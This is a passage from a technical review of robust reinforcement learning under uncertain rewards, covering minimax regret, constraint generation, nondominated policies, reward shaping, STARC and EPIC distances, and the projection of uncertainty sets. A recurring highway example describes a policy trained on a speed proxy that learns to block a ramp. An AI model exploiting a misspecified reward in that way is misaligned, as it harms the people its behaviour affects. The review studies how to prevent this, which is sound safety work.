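Outside reward learning, *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a suitable radius for each situation. For a 90% target, the calibration term gives a penalty of 0.9 to an error one unit outside the radius and 0.1 to an error one unit inside it, so the radius with the lowest average penalty covers 90% of errors. This term stops the radius from collapsing, and another term in the objective stops it from inflating. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sizes an ellipsoid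 to cover a chosen share of sampled action values. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025), a controller's average performance improved steadily as the radius grew towards a tuned value.

All these methods need data to calibrate against. A forecaster eventually sees the outcome, and an engineer can measure how well a controller performs, but nobody observes the intended reward. Designers can use careful human judgements instead, but the set's radius then bounds only the disagreement with those judges. Reward errors measured before training may also differ from the errors on the trained policy's behaviour.

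### When a large set is the right choice

A low guarantee can be useful information. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out that the people responsible can then choose to gather more data or switch to another strategy. Petrik and Russell add the option of keeping the existing policy. A set that shows that no available policy is trustworthy is useful even if it cannot rank the policies.

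The agent can make the same choice itself if it has a safe fallback. For example, we can add an action D to the three-action example, such as stopping to ask a person, with a reward known to be 0.2. At α = 1, the best mixture of A and B guarantees 0.245, so the agent chooses that mixture over D. Once α exceeds about 1.06, D has the best guarantee, and the agent always stops to ask. At α = 5, asking guarantees 0.2, whereas without D the agent would behave almost randomly and guarantee only −2.22.

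Caution gives up 0.8 reward per step here if the base reward was right, so it is worthwhile only if the possible errors are severe. Suppose A might cause a loss of 1,000. Stopping to ask is then better on average if the chance of that loss is more than about 1 in 1,250. The best argument for planning against the worst case instead of the average is that designers can rarely estimate probabilities that small. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for decisions based on predictions: fully trusting a calibrated model should gain more reward on average but lead to more frequent critical mistakes.

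The argument depends on the fallback being safe under every reward in the set. If the designers let the ball also cover D's reward, at α = 5 the agent spreads its choices over all four actions and asks for help only about 22% of the time. Some tasks have no safe fallback. For example, a car in fast traffic cannot simply stop. For those tasks, a KL penalty towards a policy people already trust is a better form of caution than a large norm ball, because the agent falls back on familiar behaviour when the set is too large.

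## How much of a reward set affects which policy is chosen?

A reward set can be wide and still leave no doubt about which policy is best. Suppose an agent in a single state has two actions. Action A earns an unknown reward w between 0 and 1, and B earns 0.6. If the designers know that w lies between 0.7 and 0.9, A is always best, and learning more about w cannot change the choice. If they know that w lies between 0.55 and 0.65, the set is half as wide, but A is best when w is above 0.6 and B is best when it is below.

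Designers can use minimax regret to measure how much of the uncertainty matters, since it compares each policy with the best alternative under the same reward. Minimax regret is 0 for the wide set and 0.025 per step for the narrow one, which the agent achieves by choosing A and C equally often.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the minimax regret criterion in the 1950s without endorsing it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) applies it to uncertain rewards. Regan and Boutilier object that max-min training optimises against the worst reward in the set, even if no policy could do well under that reward. A policy has regret under a reward only if another policy does better under that reward, so adding a constant to every policy's return doesn't change any policy's regret.

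The definition has three stages:

1. The regret of policy π under reward R is the highest return any policy achieves under R, minus J(π, R).
2. The maximum regret of π is its largest regret over all rewards in the set U.
3. The minimax regret of U is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

If a policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set. When δ is 0, the policy is optimal whichever reward in the set is the intended one.

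Max-min training and minimax regret can produce very different policies. Suppose one action earns 1 under one candidate reward and 20 under another, while a second action earns 2 and 3. Max-min training always takes the second action, which guarantees 2 instead of 1 but gives up 17 if the second reward is right. The minimax-regret policy takes the first action about 94% of the time.

This is an argument for regret, but the traffic example gives one against it. The max-min policy always merges. The minimax-regret policy blocks the ramp 2/7 of the time, because merging loses 2 if speed is the right target, while blocking loses 5 if commute time is. As long as the speed proxy is in the set, regret is measured partly against the policy that exploits it. Designers who would find any blocking unacceptable should exclude that proxy from the set or use the worst-case return.

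### Constraint generation

For a short list of candidate rewards, minimax regret takes little more work than max-min training. Designers compute the best return under each candidate, then solve one linear program for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from those returns. A flat-sided set contains infinitely many rewards, but only its corners need checking, because a policy's regret is a convex function of the reward. However, a set with a separate interval for each of 50 state-action pairs has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion.

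Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them all. Their algorithm keeps a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward and a rival policy that is optimal for it, and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret against the pairs on the list.
2. Search the whole set for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is no higher than in step 1, stop. Otherwise, add the pair to the list and return to step 1.

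In the traffic example, suppose the list starts with the speed reward and its best policy, blocking. Step 1 selects blocking, which has no regret against that pair. Step 2 finds that blocking has a regret of 5 under the commute-time reward, so it adds that reward with merging as the rival. Step 1 now selects the policy that blocks 2/7 of the time, which has a regret of about 1.43 against both pairs. Step 2 finds no pair with higher regret, so the algorithm stops. These two pairs would still be enough if the set also contained every weighted average of the two rewards.

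The first step is an ordinary linear program. The second is hard, and an interval set shows why. Let each reward vary by up to h(s, a) on either side of its base value, and let μ and μ′ be the occupancy measures of the policy and a rival. The most by which the rival can beat the policy is

(rival's base return − policy's base return) + sum of h(s, a) × |μ′(s, a) − μ(s, a)|.

As with the equal-width box, only differences in visits help the adversary, so a wide interval has no effect if the two policies visit its state-action pair equally often. For a fixed rival this sum is easy to compute, but the adversary must also choose the rival. The expression is convex in μ′, so its maximum can lie at any of an enormous number of deterministic policies.

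Regan and Boutilier search for the worst combination of reward and competing policy with a mixed-integer program that has a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. They found it practical only for small problems. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement made the search much faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%. But the relaxed search can miss the worst combination, so it gives a lower bound on minimax regret, and a guarantee needs an upper bound.

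### Why the adversary must keep to one reward

A Bellman recursion would take less computation than this search, but it lets the adversary change the reward between steps. Suppose an agent can enter one room with a known reward of 1, or another where it can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one worth between 0 and 1. A policy that enters the second room and takes the safe action has a maximum regret of 1, since no policy can earn more than 1. In the recursion, the adversary first sets the risky action's reward to 0, so that entering the second room loses 1. It then sets the same reward to 1, so that taking the safe action loses another 1, and the recursion gives a total regret of 2.

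*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) presents a recursion of this kind as exact when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent. The two-room example meets that condition because only one reward is uncertain, but the recursion still counts the loss twice. Rigter and colleagues later attached a corrigendum describing an error in the paper.

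The method for coupled uncertainties compromises by letting the adversary change its choice only every n steps. In a medical planning test with uncertain transitions, raising n from 1 to 3 lowered the average maximum regret from 0.60 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is the worst method's result for each problem. Average computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds.

### Asking only the questions that matter

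Regan and Boutilier computed minimax regret mainly to decide what to ask people. They started with an interval for each reward and asked, "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?" They set b at the interval's midpoint, so either answer halved the interval.

They compared two rules for choosing which state-action pair to ask about next. The first picks the pair with the widest interval. The second picks the pair with the highest score, which is the interval's width multiplied by how often the current policy or its worst-case rival visits the pair, whichever is more. An interval of width 4 at a pair visited for 0.1 discounted steps scores 0.4, while one of width 1 at a pair visited for 3 discounted steps scores 3. The second rule is only approximate, because it can pick a pair that both policies visit equally often, where no answer would change the comparison between them.

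The first test used 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. The discount factor was 0.95. With regret policies and visit-weighted questions, minimax regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and 67.8% of the total interval width remained at the end. Asking about the widest interval instead cut the total width to 15.6% of its original value but reduced regret more slowly. The visit-weighted method never asked about most state-action pairs but asked up to eight questions about a few, and eight halvings shrink an interval to 0.4% of its original width.

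The policy was close to optimal for the true reward after fewer than 50 questions, but the designers needed the remaining questions to prove it. Regan and Boutilier also paired both question rules with max-min policies. The regret-guided method beat these combinations even on worst-case return, except at the start, because its questions removed more of the uncertainty relevant to choosing a policy.

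The second test allocated computing resources between two servers as demand changed. With 90 states and 10 actions, it had 900 state-action pairs. Answering a question can take a lot of computation, because a server may have to run a simulation to find the value of one allocation. The regret-guided method brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions. Its questions covered an average of 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total, while visit-weighted questions based on max-min policies covered just over 68%.

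The 12% figure probably overstates how much the method saved. Each server has 4 possible allocations and 3 demand levels, so only 24 unknown utilities determine all 900 rewards, apart from the costs of moving resources. Asking about each utility directly eight times would take 192 questions. The comparison with max-min policies is more informative, because both methods were applied to the same redundant rewards.

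In both tests, a simulated user answered every question correctly. A real person's mistake can remove the intended reward from the set, and the method may then certify the wrong policy. In the four-action example, suppose w is really 0.5, which makes C best, but the person says that A's reward is at least 0.7. Minimax regret drops to 0, the questions stop, and the agent chooses A, which earns 0.1 less per step than C. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. They also note that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with the value of the states it leads to.

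### Dividing the set into regions

In the four-action example, B is best when w is below 0.4, C is best between 0.4 and 0.6, and A is best above 0.6. These three are called nondominated because each is optimal for at least one reward in the set. D is never best, so it is dominated. In larger problems too, each nondominated policy is optimal in a flat-sided region of rewards, and together these regions fill the set. Once answers have narrowed the set to a single region, minimax regret is zero.

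Nondominated policies also simplify the hard step of constraint generation, because the worst-case competing policy is always one of them. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) replaced the mixed-integer program with one small linear program for each nondominated policy. On random problems with 3 to 7 states, this took roughly a tenth of the time, excluding the time needed to find the policies.

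The number of nondominated policies depends much more on the reward than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes of the state, the average number rose only from 3.5 with 4 states to 11.3 with 64. The next table shows results for 64 states with different numbers of attributes.

| Attributes in the reward | Nondominated policies (mean) | Time to find them (mean) |
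|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

With one attribute, the choice of policy depends only on whether "yes" has a higher reward than "no", so two policies are normally enough. Each further attribute adds a trade-off against all the others.

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to find these policies. A policy is optimal for a reward exactly when the agent cannot gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Each possible deviation gives one linear inequality, and together these inequalities define the region of rewards for which the policy is optimal. The algorithm starts from any reward, finds its best policy and computes the boundaries of that policy's region. It then picks a reward just across each boundary, finds the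 best policy there, and repeats until it finds no new policies.

The running time of Oh and Kim's algorithm grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. Regan and Boutilier's earlier algorithm slows down more as that number grows, because it compares each new candidate with every policy already found. In Oh and Kim's larger tests, their algorithm was typically orders of magnitude faster.

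### How few policies are enough

Oh and Kim also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the set instead of crossing every wall. Their largest problems had 64 states, 5 actions and 4 reward parameters, with an average of 10,697 nondominated policies. The table shows how long each method took to bring the error in minimax regret below a target, and how many policies it had found by then.

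| Error in minimax regret | Oh and Kim's approximate method | Regan and Boutilier's method, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 19 seconds, 575 policies | 147 seconds, 56 policies |
| Below 5% | 26 seconds, 730 policies | 243 seconds, 72 policies |
| Below 1% | 33 seconds, 842 policies | Not reached in 20 minutes |

The older method was slower but chose its policies better, because it first explores around the policies that have most improved the approximation. It took 56 policies, about 0.5% of the total, to bring the error below 10%. Most nondominated policies, though optimal for some reward, are therefore barely better than another policy already on the list.

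To use a partial list of policies safely, designers need to know how much it leaves out. Regan and Boutilier proved that if the best policy on the list is never more than ε worse than the true optimum, the resulting policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the lowest possible. Their later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, gives an algorithm that computes ε. Within the region of the reward set where one listed policy beats the others, the shortfall is largest at a corner, so the algorithm checks the corners and adds the best policy for the corner with the largest shortfall. In tests, 500 policies reduced ε to well under 1% of its initial value. As people's answers shrink the reward set, designers can also replace policies that have become dominated with better ones.

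### The cost of an exact answer

Xu and Mannor proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard for general flat-sided reward sets, whereas max-min training on the same sets is a linear program. The difficulty comes from the number of policies that regret must be measured against. In the worst case every deterministic policy is nondominated, and with 5 actions and 64 states there are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ of them, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to that number is impractical. The exact calculation is fast when there are few nondominated policies, as with a reward built from one or two attributes.

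The choice of criterion therefore depends partly on what can be computed. Designers with a short list of candidate rewards can use either criterion. Those with a large interval set can compute worst-case return exactly but must usually approximate regret.

### Preparing two policies instead of one

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study the related question of how much a second policy helps. They assume the true model becomes known shortly before deployment, but people can prepare and approve only k policies in advance. Their algorithm divides a finite list of candidate models into k groups and finds one deterministic policy for each group to minimise the largest regret.

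Going from one policy to two consistently gave the biggest improvement. Two policies removed all regret in a power-management problem and a slippery grid with holes. In the other benchmarks, two policies reduced regret substantially, and adding more brought smaller gains.

Only one of the six kinds of benchmark varies the rewards alone. Its agent decides when to service, repair or replace a machine that wears out, under 18 combinations of repair and replacement costs. Simple methods did well when only one policy was allowed. Optimising for each of the 18 rewards separately and keeping the policy with the lowest maximum regret matched the exact algorithm at all three problem sizes. Optimising for the average reward gave a maximum regret only about 5% to 8% higher. A randomised policy might have done better than any of these, but Lutz and colleagues consider only deterministic ones.

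Their proof that the problem is NP-hard even for one policy uses candidates with different transitions, so it does not apply to a list of rewards. If the agent may randomise, the single linear program described earlier solves the problem for such a list.

The assumption that the true model becomes known fails for reward misspecification, because nobody observes the intended reward. But to choose between two prepared policies, designers only need to know which group of rewards contains the intended one, and a person might be able to tell by comparing how the two policies behave. If the benchmark results carry over, the first such comparison would help more than any later one.

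### How far this bears on deep reinforcement learning

These studies used known transitions and at most a few hundred states, and none trained a neural network. Regan and Boutilier's elicitation tests also used interval sets, in which learning one reward reveals nothing about the others. In deep reinforcement learning, a state may be a camera image or a passage of text that the agent never meets again, so designers cannot ask about state-action pairs one at a time. With a learned reward model, one human judgement can also change the scores of many other responses. The 67.8% and 12% figures therefore describe particular test problems. The irrelevant share may well be larger in deep reinforcement learning, where any policy visits a tiny fraction of the possible states, but these papers do not measure it.

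The number of nondominated policies is a more useful guide. It grew slowly with the number of states and very quickly with the number of reward attributes. Listing these policies may therefore be practical for a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of three or four features, such as grass, dirt and lava, even if its world is large. For a reward model with millions of adjustable weights, even a good partial list may be infeasible.

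The idea of weighting uncertainty by visits should transfer more easily. Developers can collect human judgements on the behaviour of the current policy and of a strong rival trained on another plausible reward, and spend less effort on behaviour that neither produces. A strong enough rival is hard to find, because deep reinforcement learning finds only the policies its training happens to reach, whereas an exact solver optimises over all policies. Deep reinforcement learning can therefore underestimate regret.

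In the highway experiment, for instance, only the larger networks found the ramp-blocking policy. A regret estimate based on small networks could therefore make speed and commute time appear to favour the same behaviour, so the designers would have no reason to ask which one people care about. If they later trained a larger network on speed alone, it could learn to block the ramp.

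## Which rewards in a set are duplicates of one another?

Two rewards can contain very different numbers and still rank every policy in the same order. A delivery robot that receives a reward of 10 for reaching a door behaves the same if its designers raise that reward to 20. Adding a suitably designed bonus for each step towards the door can also leave its behaviour unchanged.

A bonus for progress depends on where a step ends as well as where it starts, so the reward function needs a third argument. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.

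### Shaping shifts every return by the same amount

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. Designers give each state a potential, which is a number Φ(s), and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the robot, the potential might be minus the distance to the door, so a step towards the door earns more than a step away from it.

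Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With later steps discounted, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. The sum telescopes, and after T steps only two terms remain:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first of these vanishes as T grows, because γ is below 1 and a finite number of states has bounded potentials. Shaping therefore adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every path that starts in s₀, and averaging over paths gives

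J(π, R′) = J(π, R) − (average of Φ over the starting states).

The policy does not affect where it starts, so the last term is the same for every policy. All returns therefore shift by the same constant, and the ranking of policies does not change.

If an episode can end, the potential must be 0 wherever it ends. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a path runs from a state with potential 2, through one with potential 5, to the end of the episode. The first step gains 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the second loses 5, or 4.5 after discounting. The total is −2, which matches the formula. If the final state had a potential of 5 instead of 0, the term γ^T × 5 would remain in the total, and the agent could gain by ending the episode sooner.

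Two results about uncertain rewards involve shaping. In the formula that Shehab and colleagues use for the rewards behind a demonstration, ν is a potential with its sign reversed. In the analysis by Husain and colleagues, the worst reward is V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state). This is a shaped version of a reward that is 0 everywhere, so no policy can do better than any other under it.

### Other changes that preserve the ranking

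*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lists several more ways to change a reward without changing which behaviour it favours.

Next-state redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 2 in each room is equivalent to rewards of 4 and 0, or −10 and 14. Impossible transitions are an extreme case. If a robot cannot get from the kitchen to the roof in one step, the reward for doing so has no weight in the average and can take any value. Rewards in states that the agent can never reach can also take any value.

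Designers can also multiply the whole reward by a positive number. This changes every return but not their order.

In a fixed environment where the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved this theorem, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) later relied on it.

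| Change to the reward | Effect on returns | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution between next states | None | None |
| New values for impossible or unreachable transitions | None | None |
| Shaping with an average starting potential of 0 | None | None |
| Any other shaping | Adds one constant to all | None |
| Multiplication by c > 0 | Multiplies all by c | Multiplies all by c |

The effect on returns matters because max-min training compares returns across rewards. Only the changes in the first three rows produce exact duplicates for this purpose.

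A broader class of changes preserves the best policies but may reorder the rest. Preserving the best policies is enough for training on one reward, but not for max-min training, because a robust policy may be second-best under every candidate. In the earlier traffic example, merging earned 7 for speed and 6 for commute time, while blocking earned 9 and 1. If merging earned 0 for speed instead of 7, the best policy under each reward would stay the same, but the max-min policy would change from always merging to blocking 3/7 of the time.

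### Counting the duplicate directions

In an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, where the agent can reach every state, a reward function is a list of 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. How many of these numbers can vary independently without producing duplicates?

| Rewards that still differ | Independent numbers |
|---|---|
| All reward functions | 500 |
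| After averaging over next states | 50 |
| After also removing shaping that leaves returns exactly unchanged | 41 |
| After removing all shaping | 40 |

Averaging rewards over next states removes nine directions for each of the 50 state-action pairs, whatever the transition probabilities. For example, if an action has three possible next states, seven of its ten reward entries are for impossible transitions, and these account for seven directions. The other two come from changing the remaining three entries in ways that keep their probability-weighted average the same.

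A potential consists of 10 numbers, but it leaves returns exactly unchanged only if its average over the starting states is 0. Potentials that meet this condition span 9 directions, and removing those from the original 50 leaves 41. The last shaping direction adds the same constant to every return. Removing it too leaves 40, which matches the general formula in *STARC*, the number of states times one less than the number of actions.

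Shaping therefore accounts for only 9 of the 459 directions of exact duplication, or about 2%. In their paper on behaviour-discriminative shaping, Liu and colleagues propose removing shaping duplicates from uncertainty sets. They acknowledge that other kinds of duplicates exist and leave them to future work.

The 2% figure depends on how designers write the reward. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as in most of the sets considered so far, next-state redistribution is impossible and the list has 50 entries from the start. Shaping is then the only source of exact duplicates and accounts for 9 of the 50 directions, or 18%. As the number of states grows, this share approaches one divided by the number of actions, so it is larger for a robot with two actions than for one with twenty.

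### Duplicates in one environment may differ in another

Removing the largest group of duplicates first is risky because redistribution preserves returns only for particular transition probabilities. Suppose a simulator never lets the robot fall down the stairs. Rewards of −100 and 100 for falling are duplicates there, so a designer removing duplicates might keep either. In a real building, where the robot can fall, the reward of 100 would encourage it to do so.

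Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts's group prove a general version of this. Suppose two environments differ in the transition probabilities of some state-action pairs. For any average rewards assigned to those pairs, some duplicate of the original reward in the first environment has exactly those averages in the second. If the possible outcomes stay the same and only their probabilities change slightly, reaching an arbitrary average may take very large rewards. In the two-room example, if the probability of the first room rises from 50% to 51%, rewards of −10 and 14 average 1.76 instead of 2. A bound on rewards therefore limits the damage from small changes in probability, but a transition that was impossible in the first environment can still introduce a reward that nobody checked.

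Shaping is safer to remove because the telescoping proof does not use the transition probabilities. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore rank policies in the same order under any transitions. The constant by which their returns differ also stays the same if the distribution of starting states does not change.

### Choosing one reward to represent a class

To remove duplicates, designers need a rule that selects one reward, called the canonical representative, from each class of equivalent rewards. Researchers first used such rules to measure how far apart two rewards are. Ordinary distances are poor for this because they can be large even between equivalent rewards.

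EPIC, a distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. Any shaping term in R cancels out of this expression. EPIC then measures the correlation between the two resulting rewards, which also removes differences of scale. It does not remove next-state redistribution, because Gleave and colleagues designed it to work without knowledge of the transitions.

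STARC removes both kinds of duplicate. One of its rules uses any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculates V(s), that policy's expected return from state s under the reward R. The representative is then

average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

For each reward, STARC first computes how much better or worse it is to take an action once and then follow a fixed policy than to follow that policy throughout. It then rescales the resulting rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when the two original rewards rank all policies in the same order.

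STARC distance lets designers measure how close two rewards are to being duplicates. If a policy change improves the return under one reward, its loss under the other, as a share of the range from the worst return to the best, is at most a constant times the distance. Lazzati and Metelli object that a test for exact equivalence gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a single reward that differs slightly from the rest can make a whole set seem problematic.

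Skalse and colleagues compared these distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same kind of norm as EPIC. A reward in these environments has 4,096 entries, but only 96 directions affect the ranking of policies.

In larger environments, designers have to estimate the representative from samples, and duplicates become harder to recognise. With a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimated distance between a reward and its negative was 1.71, and the true distance was 2. The estimates still put the tested rewards in a sensible order, but a designer could not have identified the shaped copy as a duplicate from its distance alone.

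### Projecting an uncertainty set

Liu and colleagues apply canonical representatives to robust training. They first prove that ordinary uncertainty sets contain shaping duplicates, which are rewards that differ only by a shaping term and so rank policies identically. If a set contains every reward within some small distance of one of its members, adding a small enough multiple of any shaping term to that member produces another reward in the set. Norm balls meet this condition, as do entropy and KL sets that contain every reward close enough to some member.

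A short list of candidate rewards may contain no duplicates. A set of weighted sums of features contains shaping duplicates only if some combination of the features is a shaping term. For the delivery robot, a feature that measures discounted progress towards the door would be a shaping term, but a count of grass squares normally would not.

Liu and colleagues then project the set, which means replacing every reward in it with the representative of its shaping class. Their main theorem is that projection preserves every policy's worst-case return:

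minimum of J(π, R) over the original set = minimum of J(π, R) over the projected set.

If each reward gives every policy the same return as its representative does, then the minimum over the full set and the minimum over the representatives are taken over the same returns. Both sets therefore have the same max-min policies.

However, the proof assumes that shaping leaves returns unchanged, when in general it shifts them by a constant. Liu and colleagues therefore set the potential to 0 at the start state by convention. They say this loses no generality, because one can always add a common start state and set its potential to 0.

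### The two-action example

Liu and colleagues illustrate projection with an agent that starts in one state and chooses between two actions. Both actions lead to the same second state, and their uncertain rewards, r₁ and r₂, each lie between 0 and 1, so the set is a square. Only the difference Δ = r₁ − r₂ affects which action is better. Liu and colleagues represent each class of rewards with the same Δ in two ways. One sets the second reward to 0, which gives (Δ, 0), and the other centres the two rewards on 0, which gives (Δ/2, −Δ/2). Both reduce the square to a line segment, with Δ ranging from −1 to 1.

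The paper does not calculate worst-case returns for these sets. The calculations that follow are this report's own and assume that the episode ends when the agent reaches the second state.

Suppose a policy takes the first action with probability x. On the square, the adversary sets both rewards to 0, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. On the set of rewards (Δ, 0), the adversary chooses Δ = −1, so the worst-case return is −x. On the centred set, the return is (2x − 1)Δ/2, so the worst-case return is −|2x − 1|/2.

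| Policy | Worst case on the square | Worst case with the second reward at 0 | Worst case with centred rewards | Largest regret on any of the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Even mix | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always second | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |

All policies have the same worst-case return on the original set. With the first canonical form, the only optimal policy is to always take the second action, and with the other it is to mix the actions evenly. So this projection does not preserve worst-case returns, and the max-min policy depends on which canonical form the designers choose.

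Two rewards with the same canonical form can still differ in the worst case, because projection changes every policy's return under a reward R by a constant c(R) that depends on R but not on the policy. This constant cannot affect the ranking of policies under R, but it can affect which reward gives the lowest return. For example, the rewards (1, 1) and (0, 0) both make the agent indifferent between its actions, and both canonical forms turn them into (0, 0). But every policy earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so an adversary looking for the lowest return would choose the second.

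The theorem requires the potential to be 0 at the start state. In the example, the potential is also 0 where the episode ends, so no shaping is possible, the set contains no duplicates, and the square keeps both its dimensions. Similarly, Liu and colleagues prove that projection removes exactly one direction in problems with only one state, but it removes none if that state's potential is fixed at 0.

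Adding a new start state does not restore the lost simplification. Suppose the agent begins one step earlier, where a single action with reward 0 leads to the choice. To turn (r₁, r₂) into (r₁ − r₂, 0), the designers must give the choice state a potential of r₂. Shaping then adds γr₂ to the reward for the new first step. All returns stay the same, but the projected set still has two dimensions because the first reward depends on r₂, the constant that the projection was supposed to discard.

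The start-state condition also affects whether a representative exists. Liu and colleagues choose the reward in each class with the smallest discrepancy, using the same measure as the uncertainty set. For an entropy set, the discrepancy of the two-action reward is log(exp r₁ + exp r₂) when λ = 1. Subtracting a constant from both rewards lowers the discrepancy by that constant, so without a condition on the start state there is no smallest value. Their proof that a representative exists assumes that the discrepancy cannot decrease without limit. In their larger experiments, they add a penalty that pulls the potential at the start towards 0 but does not force it to be 0.

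### A chain with exact duplicates

The theorem works as intended when shaping can move reward from one step to another. Another original calculation shows this with a chain of three states: a start, a middle and an end. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions with rewards p and q, both of which lead to the middle. The step from the middle to the end earns m. With γ = 0.9, a policy that takes the first action with probability x has a return of

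xp + (1 − x)q + 0.9m.

The potentials of the start and end are 0, but the middle can have any potential φ. Shaping then adds 0.9φ to p and q and subtracts φ from m. The two changes cancel in every policy's return.

Suppose p and m can each lie between 0 and 1, and q between 0.2 and 0.6. The set then contains the rewards (p, q, m) = (0.1, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.37, 0.47, 0.2). Under both, the return is 0.55 for the first action and 0.65 for the second, so they are exact duplicates, with φ = 0.3.

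Setting φ = m moves the whole middle reward to the start and turns every reward into (p + 0.9m, q + 0.9m, 0). This reduces the set from three dimensions to two. Projection does not change the worst-case return, which is 0 for always taking the first action, 0.1 for an even mix and 0.2 for always taking the second action. Nor does any other canonical form that keeps the start potential at 0. Some representatives lie outside the original set, since p + 0.9m can reach 1.9, but this is harmless because each gives the same returns as a reward inside the set.

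### A canonical form can be a choice of baseline

Without the start-state condition, projection can still produce a sensible objective, though a different one. Under the STARC rule, the return of a policy π becomes

J(π, R) − J(fixed policy, R).

Max-min training on the projected set therefore maximises the worst-case improvement over the fixed policy. In the two-action example, using "always second" as the fixed policy gives the form (Δ, 0), and using an even mix gives the centred form. In both cases, the fixed policy scores 0 under every reward and no alternative beats it under all of them, so training selects the fixed policy.

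Designers have used such baselines deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored paths relative to average behaviour on the training maps, and Eisenstein and colleagues pulled the scores of each pair of responses towards a sum of zero, much like the centred form. A baseline makes sense if designers trust the fixed policy and want to be sure of improving on it, but less sense if it results from a rule they chose only to remove duplicates.

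### Regret is the same for every canonical form

Minimax regret avoids the problem because adding a constant to every policy's return leaves regret unchanged. In the two-action example, regret is (1 − x)Δ when the first action is better and x|Δ| when the second is. For a given x, it depends only on Δ, which ranges from −1 to 1 in all three sets. The even mix therefore minimizes maximum regret in each set, at 0.5.

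Designers who measure regret can thus remove all shaping duplicates, including those that shift returns, and can choose any canonical form. They still need to put the rewards on a common scale, and minimax regret is harder to compute.

The choice of criterion matters most for sets that consist entirely of duplicates, which human data can produce. Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward in a known environment:

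- Demonstrations by someone who maximises reward plus entropy leave next-state redistribution and shaping undetermined, along with rewards for transitions that the agent can never make.
- Noisy comparisons between whole paths, if they follow the Bradley–Terry model, leave shaping that shifts every return by one constant, along with rewards for unreachable transitions.
- The same kind of comparisons between fragments of paths, including single steps, leave only the rewards for impossible transitions undetermined.

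Collecting comparisons of fragments can therefore remove shaping duplicates, although the result assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards within it. Someone who also considers where the fragment leads may in effect add their own potential.

With unlimited demonstrations of the first kind, every reward that fits the data ranks policies in the same order, so the designers know enough to choose a policy in that environment. But if the rewards have no bounds, shaping can lower all returns by any amount, and no policy has a finite worst-case return. All policies then tie under max-min training, while minimax regret selects the best one, with a regret of 0. Bounding the rewards limits the shift, and max-min training then also selects the best policy, as long as the set contains only one class of duplicates. With several classes, the adversary can lower returns further in some than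 in others, so the choice of policy may depend on how much shaping the bounds allow in each class.

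## Does removing duplicate rewards improve training?

In their paper on behaviour-discriminative shaping, Liu and colleagues trained policies on nine tasks, with and without shaping duplicates, and got higher scores on every task without the duplicates. They attribute the gains to the adversary no longer wasting updates on rewards that rank every policy in the same order. But eight of the tasks had no adversary during training, so something else must explain most of the gains.

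### How duplicates could waste an adversary's effort

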